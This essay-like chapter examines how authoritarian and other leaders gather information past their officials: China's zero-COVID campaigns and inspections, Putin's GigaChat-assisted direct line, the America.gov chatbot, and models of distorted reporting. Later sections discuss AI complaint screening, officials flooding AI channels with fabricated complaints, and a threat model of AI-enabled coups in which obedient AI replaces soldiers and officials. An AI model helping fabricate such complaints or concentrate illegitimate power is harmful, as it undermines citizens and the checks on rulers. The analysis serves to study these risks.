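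Perry's evidence from other provinces suggests why this might happen. Officials chose prosperous villages as models because these were easier to present as successes, while officials in poor areas tended to report falsely. In Wen county, Henan, party leaders sent public employees back to their home villages to pull up crops planted in front of houses and along roads, in the name of "village beautification". Poor villagers who objected risked losing their welfare payments. Elsewhere, officials moved people into housing blocks at the villagers' expense and made money from the vacated land.

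A superior on a short visit can see a new road or a row of new houses but can't easily tell whether the residents wanted them. No outside team was asking the villagers of Wen county about their crops. Participation also slows construction, since people with a real say may refuse. An official with a target and a deadline therefore has good reason to keep the council but stop listening to it.

### Neighbourhood mobilisation under zero-COVID

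From 2020 until late 2022, China tried to stamp out every outbreak of COVID-19. The government relied heavily on residents' committees, the lowest tier of urban administration, together with subdistrict offices, party members and volunteers. The Diplomat reported in June 2022 that they had mobilised residents to take tests, go into quarantine and hand over data on their movements. The public took part on an enormous scale, but officials were managing them, and nobody had asked them to judge the officials' performance.

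The zero-Covid policy rewarded local officials for strictness, which showed loyalty to Xi whether or not it served public health. Some sprayed disinfectant indiscriminately, put up barricades or killed pets, and residents' committees reportedly extended lockdowns against official guidelines. The Shanghai doctor Zhang Wenhong called for a more sustainable approach to the Omicron variant in March 2022 and soon disappeared from public view. As in the Great Leap Forward, officials risked much more by questioning the policy than by going too far.

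When Shanghai reopened on 1 June, representatives of its government denied that the city had ever been in lockdown. They said the residents' committees had imposed the restrictions on their own authority. Higher officials had used the committees to enforce the policy and could now blame them for it. Protests in parts of Shanghai, Beijing and Tianjin appear to have won residents some concessions. Residents got these by making trouble for local officials, who then bargained with them, and not through any channel the campaign had provided.

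### When officials run the campaign

Managed campaigns are attractive to a ruler. The inspections got information from the public and frightened officials, two of the things Mao had wanted, without factional war or military rule. Shen and colleagues note that the inspections substantially disrupted production and people's lives, but this harm is small compared with the 1.1 to 1.6 million deaths of the Cultural Revolution.

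The public has lost the ability to keep up the pressure. Complaints on the ministry's ordinary hotline and website rose by 29 to 40 percent while a team was in the province, then fell back quickly after it left. Shen and colleagues suggest that residents expected more from the ministry than from the local bureaus, which handled complaints again once the team had gone. The residents of Guiyang had to wait for the next inspection, without organisations like those of the 1967 rebels, which could go on harassing a factory director for years.

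Local governments also stayed in charge of fixing the problems. The provinces wrote their own correction plans, and in Guiyang much of the pressure on Laoganma after April came from city and provincial authorities that had done nothing about the fumes for years. This worked because the central government was still watching, and it would work less well for the thousands of smaller cases that never reached the national news.

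Punishment fell mostly on junior officials. Of the 18,199 officials held to account, only 875, or less than 5 percent, were county leaders or held higher rank. Some imbalance is expected because there are more junior officials, but an environmental officer who ignores a factory's fumes is often doing what the city's leaders want. If a campaign punishes the officer and spares those leaders, other officers learn to keep better records, and the leaders have little reason to change.

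The greatest loss is that residents are not invited to say that the rules themselves are wrong. The leadership picks the subject of each campaign, and residents can report a factory that breaks the central government's rules. For pollution this limit hardly matters, since the government and the factory's neighbours want much the same thing. It was a serious problem in Shanghai in 2022, when many residents objected to the Covid policy itself and the nearest official body they could complain to was the committee enforcing it.

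## Presidential AI channels in Russia and the United States

Russians whose local officials don't solve their problems can appeal to the president, at least in the two weeks before his annual call-in programme. Vladimir Putin has answered questions from the public on live television almost every year since 2001. The programme, which Russians still call the direct line, is now also his end-of-year press conference and is officially named "Results of the Year with Vladimir Putin". People sent a record 3.2 million appeals to the 2025 edition, most often about social benefits, health care, the work of government bodies and the state of the roads.

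Since 2024 the organisers have used GigaChat, a language model made by the state-controlled bank Sberbank, to help them read the public's messages to Putin. This makes the programme a direct AI channel, a system in which AI takes in, answers or sorts messages between a national leader's office and the public. In September 2026 President Donald Trump launched a US government chatbot on the website America.gov. The two systems look alike to a user, but GigaChat collects what people want to tell Putin, while America.gov mainly helps them find government services.

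### How an appeal gets in

Herman Gref, who runs Sberbank, described the changes for 2026 to Putin and the cabinet on 5 November. In earlier years, an answering machine gave callers one minute to dictate their problem. Kommersant's *A Neural Network Will Listen to Russians Calling the Direct Line* (2026) reports Gref as saying that about half of the calls got no follow-up, because many callers ran out of time, got muddled or left no contact details. The machine also overloaded the lines of Rostelecom, the national telephone company.

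GigaChat has replaced the answering machine. People can call it at any hour and talk for up to 30 minutes, while it asks follow-up questions and records the answers. It also asks people who write in for more information if they leave out something important. Gref expects this to let officials decide nine out of ten such appeals without going back to the sender. The Popular Front (2026), a political movement that Putin founded in 2011 and that helps run the programme, reports that callers may refuse the extra questions and that a Sberbank vice-president promised the system would show "empathy".

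GigaChat then works out which agency and department should deal with the appeal. It could already sort appeals by topic and urgency, but the routing is new this year, as Putin's press secretary, Dmitry Peskov, explained in Life.ru's *Peskov Describes AI's New Capabilities on Putin's Direct Line* (2026). Ananyeva (2026) reports in *GigaChat Sends "Urgent" Direct Line Appeals for Priority Checking* that appeals mentioning a threat to life or safety, or a severe social injustice, go to a priority check that always involves a person. In 2025 GigaChat picked out 6,000 appeals that could not wait for the broadcast, and the organisers passed them on early.

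People still staff the call centre. Rostelecom provides more than 150 operators, and the Popular Front sends volunteers, some of them veterans of the war in Ukraine.

### How much time it saves

Before the organisers had AI, they read about half of the appeals by the time Putin went on air. Gref said in PRIME's *Gref Explains How Sber Processes Every Appeal to the Direct Line* (2026) that GigaChat read all three million in 2025, taking an average of three seconds for each. He was talking about appeals sent by text message or messaging app, so this does not contradict his figure for telephone calls. Reading them one after another at that speed would take 104 days, so Sberbank must process many at the same time. Chávez had hired 200 people to handle less than a tenth as many requests.

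State media have published a more impressive-sounding figure for 2026. Mamaev (2026), in *GigaChat Processes About 100 Appeals a Minute from Russians to the Direct Line*, quotes a Sberbank specialist who said this meant less than a second for each appeal. Appeals were also arriving at roughly 100 a minute. When the article appeared on 7 December, the lines had been open for almost eleven days and had received just over 1.5 million appeals. Earlier totals from the same news site, Vesti, fit the same pattern.

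| Time of report | Appeals since the lines opened on 27 November | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November, 17:02 | More than 105,000 | 103 |
| 1 December, 10:01 | More than 660,000 | 104 |
| 7 December, 21:05 | More than 1.5 million | 96 |

So the figure of 100 a minute probably measures how fast Russians were sending appeals. GigaChat was keeping up, which is what the organisers need, but the figure is little guide to how many more it could handle.

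The time saved after the broadcast matters more to the people who appealed. In Mironov's *How Putin's Direct Line Has Changed in Three Years* (2026), Lyudmila Kappusheva, who heads the Popular Front's branch in Karachay-Cherkessia in the North Caucasus, recalled that regional staff used to spend up to half a year going through appeals and calling people back. She said this now takes them much less time.

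Gref also forecast five times as many detailed appeals in 2026. This seems possible, since half an hour allows much more detail than a minute, but he was promoting his bank's product and did not define "detailed". Even if he is right, the total number of appeals may not rise fivefold. If detailed appeals do increase that much, the agencies that have to act on them will have more to read but no more money for pensions or roads.

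### What became of the 2025 appeals

On Putin's instructions, the Popular Front follows up the appeals. Its executive head, Mikhail Kuznetsov, reported at the November meeting that agencies had considered 81 percent of the appeals from 2025 and favourably resolved a third of those considered, according to a Front press release relayed in Pskov News Agency's *Mikhail Kuznetsov* (2026). His percentages imply roughly these numbers.

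| Position in early November 2026 | Share | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Considered, with a favourable result | 27% | 860,000 |
| Considered, with no favourable result so far | 54% | 1.73 million |
| Not yet considered | 19% | 610,000 |

Agencies had therefore still not considered about 600,000 appeals more than ten months after people sent them. GigaChat had read the written appeals before the 2025 broadcast, so slow reading in Moscow does not explain the delay. Still, 860,000 favourable results are a lot, even if some would have happened anyway.

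Kuznetsov also said that 50 percent of people were satisfied with how their case had ended, up from 46 percent a year earlier. Kazakov (2026) reports in *Popular Front* that the Front got this figure by telephoning people itself, but does not say how many it reached. The figure is odd, because only a third of the considered appeals had a favourable result. Some people may have been content with a good explanation, or the Front may have reached more of those whose problems were easy to solve. Others may not have wanted to tell the president's movement that his programme had failed them.

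The Front, Sberbank and the state media that publish the results all have a clear interest in good results. An outside survey of a random sample of people who appealed would be much better evidence.

The best results are rule changes, because they also help people who never appealed. Viktor Mostakov, 92, lived through part of the siege of Leningrad but was one week short of the time required for official survivor status. After he and other veterans appealed, the St Petersburg legislature dropped the requirement. Kuznetsov also credited the 2025 appeals with a benefit for more than 40,000 large families whose income was slightly over the limit. *Social Fund Recalculates Pensions of 400,000 Mothers of Large Families After Direct Line Appeals* (Parlo, 2026) reports another such change. In each case the rule had probably excluded people unintentionally, and large numbers of similar letters are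 a good way to find such mistakes.

The appeals also led the government to put online glucose monitoring services on a list of exceptions to internet restrictions. People with diabetes can now keep using these services when the authorities restrict access, though the restrictions have continued.

### Back to the same officials

Complaints made on the direct line bypass local officials. A governor cannot stop a resident from calling Moscow or remove the call from the total. In the Chinese system that Pan and Chen studied, officials could withhold such complaints.

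On the way down, the appeal returns to the ordinary bureaucracy. GigaChat sends it to the body responsible for solving the problem, which is often the one that caused it. A town that neglects a road may also have to answer the complaint about it. The town needs to know where the road is, and a pension office needs to know whose pension is wrong, so officials will frequently learn who complained about them. An accusation of bribery should not go to the accused office, but GigaChat can prevent this only if someone has instructed it to treat such appeals differently.

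Automatic routing could remove a safeguard. The Front's staff took months to sort appeals by hand, but someone outside the agency being complained about had to read each one. If GigaChat now forwards an ordinary appeal at once, the first person to read it may work for that agency. Urgent appeals carry less of this risk because a person checks them first.

The Front calls people back afterwards. In Telyashev's *How the Popular Front Closes an Appeal to Putin's Direct Line* (2026), Kuznetsov says that it closes a case only after the person has confirmed whether they are satisfied. This is a sensible precaution, because an agency cannot then simply report that it has solved the problem, as Chávez's literacy trainers could. But the rule would still allow the Front to close a case when the person says they are not satisfied.

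### Who chooses what Putin sees

Putin could not read even the 6,000 urgent appeals himself, since at one minute each they would take him 100 hours. On 7 December he held a meeting in the Kremlin about what people had written, according to Vedomosti's *Putin Discusses Appeals to the Direct Line at Kremlin Meeting* (2026). What he learns at such a meeting depends on which appeals his staff bring and how they summarise the rest.

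A joint editorial team that includes the Popular Front prepares the programme. The team can give Putin a count of all complaints by topic and region, which he could not have had when staff had time to open only some of the messages. If letters about a medicine shortage triple in one region, he could hear about it before the health ministry reports it. But the team also picks the individual stories, which are likely to make a stronger impression than a table, and nobody outside the team can compare its choices with the millions of appeals it left out.

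The categories used to sort appeals also affect what Putin learns. The system matches each appeal to a responsible agency, which works for a request for a new boiler but not for an appeal to end the war, since only Putin could grant that. GigaChat could still count anti-war appeals if the organisers asked for a category for them, but they might prefer not to have one. Without one, Putin would learn much more about boilers than about what people think of the war, his main decision. People who oppose the war also have good reason not to say so to a state bank's telephone system that asks for their contact details.

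Sberbank is also in an awkward position. It serves a large part of the Russian population, so some of the complaints must concern it. The Front lists it and Rostelecom, which runs the telephone lines, among the companies that handled complaints best, with close to 95 percent processed. At the same meeting, Kuznetsov thanked the bank and Gref for their partnership. Both companies may well deserve their place on the list, but they help run the channel that people use to complain about them.

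### Does it frighten officials?

In front of Putin, Kuznetsov praised five regions, including Rostov and Novosibirsk, for handling almost all of their appeals, and said that Ingushetia, Kalmykia, Dagestan, Kurgan and Ivanovo had to do better. He also said that the tax service, the emergencies ministry, the economy ministry and the environmental inspectorate needed special attention.

This embarrasses a governor, and Putin can add to the embarrassment by taking up a case on air. That may be enough to improve service even if nobody gets punished, as in Chen, Pan and Xu's experiment. But the Front's account of the meeting mentions no dismissals or penalties. Putin thanked Kuznetsov and asked him to report any difficulties.

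The ranking also seems to reward officials for processing appeals, whether or not they help anyone. An office that sends everyone a polite refusal could rank above one that spends weeks repairing a roof. In the terms of the earlier model, officials will answer because answering lowers their chance of punishment. If the Front ranked regions by how many people said their problem was solved, officials would have more reason to solve problems, but also more reason to pressure people before the Front called them.

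The programme also supplies no one to replace the officials it embarrasses, since its volunteers only take calls. The Front comes closest to replacing officials when it arranges help that the state does not provide, such as free driving lessons for mothers of large families in several Siberian cities. Chávez arranged such help on a far larger scale through his missions.

### A mandate without a vote

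The direct line is probably most effective at giving Putin a popular mandate. State media publish the number of appeals as it climbs, and the organisers announce any record. Most people who write want something fixed and may not support Putin at all. But the 3.2 million appeals suggest that a great many Russians see him as the person who can get things done, and make him look like their ally against the officials who serve under him.

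He runs little risk in gaining it. The people who appeal don't meet one another, form an organisation or elect anyone, and their next opportunity comes a year later. Gorbachev's voters elected deputies who could speak for them, whereas a caller to GigaChat can at most get a specific problem fixed, such as a damaged road. AI strengthens this effect, because a caller who has talked for half an hour to a chatbot that doesn't rush them may well feel that the president's office has heard them, whatever the agency does next.

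### America.gov

America.gov, a website where a chatbot answers visitors' questions, opened on 29 September 2026. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer and a co-founder of Airbnb, led its development. Trump signed an executive order the same day that told all agencies to integrate their websites with it. The site's functions were limited at first, but Trump said it would eventually handle tasks such as passport applications and access to health and retirement benefits, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump Unveils AI Chatbot for US Government Services* (2026).

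Users soon asked the chatbot whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election, which Trump falsely maintains he won. It answered that federal assessments had not found enough to change the outcome. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, welcomed "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found that the chatbot generally relied on government records even when these contradicted the president.

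A day later, the chatbot answered the same question about fraud with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." New Vision's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back from Debunking Trump* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, said it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under his predecessor, Joe Biden, was the worst ever. If someone did intervene, they seem to have restricted a subject rather than banned all disagreement with the president.

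For only a day, the public could get federal officials' findings about the election through a website that the president had launched himself. This was nearly the reverse of a bypass, since the public received the officials' findings despite the president's version of events. Mao had to remove several powerful men before he could rely on the party's newspaper, but whoever runs a chatbot can change its answer for the whole country overnight. The administration may not have done so here, but users cannot tell from the answers, which gives them reason to be wary of the next one.

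### Why a service portal is only a partial bypass

America.gov lets people avoid some officials, since they can ask one website instead of searching thousands or waiting on an agency's telephone line. But officials still have to issue passports, and someone who asks the site about one is seeking a service, not telling the president that the passport office is slow or dishonest.

The site could nevertheless produce some information as a by-product. If thousands of people in one state asked in the same week why their benefits had not arrived, the White House could learn of the problem from a count of their questions before the agency reported it. This could be valuable because nobody had set out to complain. It would only work if somebody counted the questions and passed the result to people outside the agency. Trump presented the site as a way to make services faster and easier, not as a way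 to check on agencies.

The site does even less to serve the other functions. Agencies have to connect their websites under an ordinary presidential order, without any pressure from the public. The chatbot may take over some call-centre work, but it has no authority to decide claims. If the site became popular, Trump could cite the number of visitors as a mandate, but people can look up an office's opening hours without supporting him against anyone.

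America.gov could become a fuller bypass with fairly small changes. It would need a way for people to report that an office had lost their application or treated them unfairly, and someone outside that office to read the reports and check what happened next. Russia has a version of both, run by people loyal to the president.

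## Whether AI could tell rulers what officials hide

Rulers have usually had to choose between hearing from a few people in detail and hearing very little from each of many. AI largely removes that tradeoff, because a language model can hold millions of conversations at once and ask each person when an official demanded a bribe, how much he wanted and who else was there. Software can then compare the answers with official reports. If county officials report that they have paid all their teachers and 400 teachers say they haven't been paid, the ruler's office could find out the same day, from a summary that no local or provincial official had edited.

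Such messages can be informative even under heavy censorship. Qin, Stromberg and Wu found that posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, predicted protests and other collective action a day ahead and corruption charges a year ahead. People were evidently posting useful information about officials in public, but we can't tell from this result how much hidden corruption the posts revealed. Charges cover only the people the party chose to prosecute, and some posts may have prompted the investigations.

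Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, suggests in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that automated surveillance might ease the delegation problem, because a government would depend less on people with their own incentives. The same reasoning applies to complaints.

### How false reports build up

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the name "dictator's dilemma" to the trouble that a ruler who can punish anyone has in finding out what is going on. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, turns it into a mathematical model. Let *v* be the gap between the country's true position and the ruler's target, which is negative when the country falls short. Let *e* be the part of the gap that advisers hide, so the ruler sees only *v* − *e*. The two change over time as follows:

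*dv* = *α*(*e* − *v*) *dt* + *σ* *dW*

*de* = −*k* *g*(*e*, *v*) *dt*

Here *α* is the speed at which the ruler's orders take effect, and *σ* *dW* stands for random shocks such as bad weather. The constant *k* sets how fast the reports become less accurate. The function *g* is roughly the size of the true gap while the errors are small, and it is never negative, so advisers never hide less than before. Putkaradze's reason is that an adviser who suddenly became honest would have to explain why things looked worse, and could hardly admit to having lied.

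Putkaradze sets *α* at 0.5 a month and *k* at 0.05. Suppose steel output is 10 units below plan and the advisers admit to only 2. The ruler corrects half of the visible gap each month, which is 1 unit instead of 5. Meanwhile, the advisers hide another half unit. Eventually they hide the whole shortfall, and the ruler stops correcting it. The advisers keep adding to the error, so output appears slightly above plan, and the ruler eases off and lets it fall further. In Putkaradze's simulations, the true gap shrinks to about a tenth of its original size in the first year, then grows to several times that size within 150 months.

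Asking more advisers does not help. Putkaradze also simulates a ruler who averages reports from ten advisers, and the average is wrong in the same way because all ten have the same reason to distort the truth.

The model has only one level of advisers, so it does not directly show that fewer levels of officials would help. A simple extension with invented numbers suggests they would. If each level passes on 80 percent of the bad news it receives, about 33 percent reaches the ruler through five levels, compared with 80 percent through one.

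AI might help more by reporting when this month's figure is worse than last month's, since software has no career to protect. In Putkaradze's simulation, when advisers can take back small errors, the country usually settles close to the target, although a run of severe shocks can still push it off course. But the people who run the software could soften its summaries to protect their own careers. If they did, the ruler would only get one more softened report on top of those from his advisers.

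The historical evidence for the model is weak. Putkaradze fits it to the difference between official Soviet grain figures and lower Western estimates for 1928–40. That difference indicates how false the published figures were, but not what Stalin privately believed, and many other theories would also predict a growing error. The model is more useful as a clear account of how honest correction breaks down.

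### When people censor themselves

Putkaradze's ruler would benefit from seeing the country directly, but the public hides things too. Yang (2023), in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, argues that the more a government represses people, the less AI can learn from what they write. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested this by scoring 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity.

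The software censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, a later version of the study, Yang adds that accuracy suffered especially during political crises, when people say things they had kept to themselves, in language that is rare in the software's training data. According to Farrell, adding more data of the same kind made almost no difference, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly. Farrell does not report the size of these effects, so it is hard to judge how much they would hinder a real censor.

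The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) considers the foreign data less useful. He points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on Western platforms, and that human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases. The two accounts are compatible, since foreign posts could improve the software a good deal and still leave it worse than it would be if people in China wrote freely.

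Yang tested software that decides what to delete, but a complaint channel, which has to understand what people mean, would have some of the same trouble. Chinese internet users may write that the police "invited" someone "to tea" when they mean questioning, and a model that has seen few plain accounts of police abuse could take this literally. Recent language models should do better because they learn from text from all over the world.

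A government's own censorship could undo this advantage. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts 2021) found that language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, learned very different associations for concepts such as democracy and freedom than software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia. In Truex's interview, the political scientist Jennifer Pan says that when she asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about tickets for the Great Wall, it deleted the whole conversation once Mao came up. A villager's complaint about a demolished house might also mention a forbidden subject, so a government would probably have to exempt the AI that reads complaints from the rules it imposes on other AI.

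No exemption helps with complaints that people never send. Suppose officials mistreat 1,000 people in one county, where 20 percent of victims dare to complain, and 5,000 in another, where only 2 percent do. The ruler receives 200 complaints from the first county and 100 from the second, and concludes that the first is twice as bad. AI could catch some of these errors by comparing complaints with other records, such as hospital admissions for injuries, unless the second county's officials control those too.

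A channel that hides names from the county could reassure someone who fears the county's party secretary, but not someone who fears the ruler, because the ruler owns the channel. Law describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi Jinping's interest in immortality in 2025, but the message never arrived. Anyone who has experienced this will assume that a state chatbot keeps a record too. Talgatova notes that monitoring can itself silence the people who supply information.

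Follow-up questions are one of AI's main advantages, but they increase the risk to people who complain. A date, a place and the names of witnesses make a complaint much easier to check and its sender much easier to identify. The people who accepted Mao's invitation to criticize the party in 1957 would have been no safer if an AI had recorded their criticisms.

### Sorting 1.5 million complaints

Even when people do write, somebody has to decide which complaints to investigate. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the "autocrat's calibration dilemma." A system that estimates probabilities needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is lower, the system misses fewer real cases but accuses more innocent people.

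Software that looks for dissidents can flag far more innocent people than real threats, because dissidents are very rare. If a million people include ten real threats and the software is 99 percent accurate, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Abuse by officials should make up a much larger share of complaints than dissidents do of the population, so software that screens complaints should have the same problem to a lesser degree.

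In an invented example, 2 percent of 1.5 million complaints, or 30,000, describe real abuse. At the middle threshold, the software correctly classifies 95 percent of the real complaints and 95 percent of the unfounded ones. The other rows show what might happen if the ruler moved the threshold.

| Threshold | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | Unfounded complaints flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
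|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29,700 | 300 | 220,500 | 12% |
| Middle | 28,500 | 1,500 | 73,500 | 28% |
| High | 21,000 | 9,000 | 7,350 | 74% |

Software that is right 95 percent of the time is therefore wrong in 72 percent of the cases it flags, because unfounded complaints far outnumber well-founded ones. If checking a flag takes one working day, the 102,000 flags in the middle row would occupy about 460 investigators for a year. A large state could employ that many, but treating the flags as findings of guilt would be a serious mistake.

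A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it is also right 95 percent of the time, 88 percent of the complaints that both tests flag will be real. But independence is hard to achieve. Running the same model twice tends to repeat its mistakes, and neighbours who complain about the same official may have heard the same rumour. In 1768 many villagers would sincerely have confirmed one another's stories about soul-stealing.

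Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between strict and lax settings, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the sudden end of China's zero-COVID controls in December 2022, which fits only loosely because the leadership abandoned a whole policy rather than just adjusting a cutoff. But such swings are plausible in the handling of complaints. After a scandal, a ruler would want to hear every complaint, and a few months later the investigators would have far more cases than they could handle.

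### How officials could game the channel

Local officials would have strong reasons to interfere. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to hide incidents when the leadership demands stability and to exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. They also cite a case from Henan in 2022, when people who had lost access to their savings in rural banks planned to travel there to protest. Officials reportedly turned their pandemic health codes red, which kept them from travelling. The central government had wanted the codes for public health, but local officials could change what went into the system.

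A complaint channel is easier to tamper with, because it has to accept messages from anyone. Suppose 200 people in a county complain that officials have seized their land. An official with a language model could send 10,000 complaints about potholes, each in different words. Land seizures would then make up about 2 percent of the county's messages and might drop out of the summary. The official could also invent accusations against a rival, or tell residents which words to avoid. Pan says it is unclear whether AI will make sorting through information easier overall, because the same models also produce much more of it.

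Chinese officials already post on a large scale. Qin and colleagues estimated that 600,000 accounts in their data had ties to the government and wrote 4 percent of the Weibo posts about politics and economics. These accounts were more common in areas where internet censorship was heavier and newspapers were more strongly pro-government. If fake complaints followed the same pattern, they would do the most damage where the ruler had the fewest other sources.

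The obvious way to protect the channel from officials is to make people prove who they are, since a single official can't easily obtain 10,000 identities. But identity checks discourage frightened people, which makes the channel less useful to the officials' victims. Cryptography partly solves this by letting people prove they are real residents without revealing who they are. They would still have to trust the state's software, though, and the details of a complaint could still identify the sender.

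### The people who write the categories

As with Putin's direct line, what the ruler learns depends on how someone chooses to sort and summarise the messages. Suppose the police beat a man while evicting him from his house. The system could file his complaint under housing, public order or police abuse. If it files all such complaints under housing, the ruler sees no police abuse, although nobody has deleted anything. An instruction to write "constructive" summaries could have a similar effect.

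The person who makes these choices might be an official in the ruler's office or an engineer at a company. Private firms already do some of this work. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, analyse an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company built and sells. Like Sberbank, such a firm may be the subject of some of the complaints. It may also exaggerate how reliable its system is, a risk Anastasopoulos and Lian raise about surveillance vendors. Pan adds that if most people come to rely on a few models, whoever controls those models will have great influence.

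Replacing thousands of county officials with one central team is still an improvement in some respects, because the ruler has fewer people to watch and can question them directly. Since 2022, China has required large platforms to file details of their recommendation systems with the national internet regulator, and a ruler could demand similar records of a complaint system's categories and instructions. But one bad decision by the central team would affect reports from the whole country. When thousands of officials distort their reports separately, the reports still differ in ways the ruler could notice.

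A ruler could also check the summaries by reading a small random sample of the original messages. If a subject makes up 3 percent of all messages, a sample of 100 has about a 95 percent chance of including it. Reading 100 messages would take an afternoon. This would expose a team that had left out a common grievance, provided the team did not choose the sample. It would rarely turn up a secret that only a few people knew.

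### How much better AI would help

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove the calibration dilemma, and Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, says that new algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the data problem. Neither claim rules out substantial improvement. In the complaint example, raising accuracy from 95 to 99 percent would cut the false flags from 73,500 to 14,700, and about two-thirds of all flags would then be correct. Better models should also correctly interpret more coded language and detect more copied complaints and more contradictions with official records.

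AI will still misjudge some complaints, because a complaint gives only one side of a story. It cannot tell from a message alone whether an official took money in a private room. Someone has to check bank records or talk to witnesses, and AI can help with that only if local officials do not control the evidence.

Fear is a different kind of limit, and better AI might even make it worse, because the more a machine can infer from a message, the more a cautious person will leave out. A ruler can learn more by punishing people less. In Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues' *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (2022), the government limits its censorship to stay informed. The drawback for the ruler is that people who can speak to him more freely can usually speak to one another more freely too.

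Rulers may therefore learn a lot about bribes and unpaid wages, which people can report while professing loyalty, and much less about opposition to their own policies. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that China's anti-lockdown movement of 2022 grew over months despite extensive online censorship and surveillance. By November protesters were holding up blank sheets of paper. The leadership may already have known how angry people were and kept the policy anyway, in which case better information would have made little difference.

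## Whether AI could discipline or replace officials

A ruler who learns through AI that a governor takes bribes still needs someone to arrest the governor. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance does not enforce anything by itself. Rulers still depend on people to use force, and those people can shirk, disobey or defect. In the delivery business, the "last mile" is the final stretch to the customer's door, which is often the hardest part of the journey.

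Several rulers have been disobeyed by their own soldiers or officials. In 1967 soldiers in Wuhan backed the faction that then kidnapped Mao's envoys, and cadres in China's counties turned on their superiors. In 1991 some Soviet army units refused to act for the men who had detained Gorbachev. Better surveillance might have warned these leaders sooner, but it would not have made their soldiers more obedient.

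### Watching officials more closely

AI can still make officials easier to discipline. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarises an article co-written with the security expert Bruce Schneier. The article argues that autocrats can use AI to depend less on their subordinates, either by monitoring them more closely or by replacing them.

A Chinese monitoring system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

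The model of punishment from the opening section helps explain how good detection can fail. An official who disobeys is punished only if someone detects the offence and someone then acts on it, so the chance of punishment, *p*, is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that someone acts on a detected offence. Suppose again that an official loses 10 if punished and 1 by obeying, and that nobody punishes officials who obey.

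| | Chance of detection | Chance that someone acts | *p* | Expected penalty | Does the official obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.5 | No |
| AI monitoring, ordinary enforcement | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4.5 | Yes |
| AI monitoring, enforcers protect colleagues | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.9 | No |

AI monitoring works well in the second row, where enforcement is mediocre, but fails in the third, where investigators and their friends in local government drop nine cases out of ten. Zero Trust is only weak evidence for Lian's argument, though, because a more determined leadership in Beijing could have taken over the system and sent its own investigators.

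The example also leaves out mistakes. Software that flags honest officials raises their chance of punishment too, and whoever sets its threshold faces the same choice that Anastasopoulos and Lian call the calibration dilemma.

A ruler can search the same records for disloyalty. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot fully observe what they do or think. AI can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. In those records, an official who delays an illegal order may look much like one who delays an inspection to protect a friend.

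Such monitoring would frighten officials, but it could also make them overzealous, as Mao's distrust made Ke Qingshi in 1957. Officials who think a computer is scoring their loyalty have a similar incentive to prove it in ways that harm other people.

### Doing without the people

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), argues that anyone who wanted to seize power, or keep it illegally, has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that their ability to refuse has been an important protection. That protection would disappear if AI systems that obeyed one leader could do the work of these soldiers and officials. The argument mostly concerns AI much more capable than the systems of 2025, including AI that controls military robots.

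Lian's objection applies as long as people do the enforcing. Davidson and colleagues ask what happens once machines do it instead, so the disagreement is largely about which tasks machines can take over and how soon.

AI systems have already taken over much of the work of handling information. GigaChat reads and sorts letters to Putin. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, has said the committee's software searches terabytes of video and has identified hundreds of suspects. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, says that some of its presenters are AI-generated. Gunitsky contrasts these presenters with Marina Ovsyannikova, who walked onto a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

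Software can also carry out some punishments without a police officer having to be there. It can freeze an official's bank account, cancel his travel permit or lock him out of his email. In Henan in 2022, local officials stopped protesters from travelling by changing the colour of their health codes.

Making an arrest, searching a house or mending a road requires a person or machine to be there. Weber (2025) explains in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that China's present system is corrupt, costly and heavily dependent on human effort, and that the Communist Party wants AI to do more of this physical work through drones, autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. That is still a plan, and today a ruler who wanted to remove a governor with armed supporters would need soldiers.

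Governments have also announced ambitious targets for using AI in office work. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Neither figure measures work AI has already taken over.

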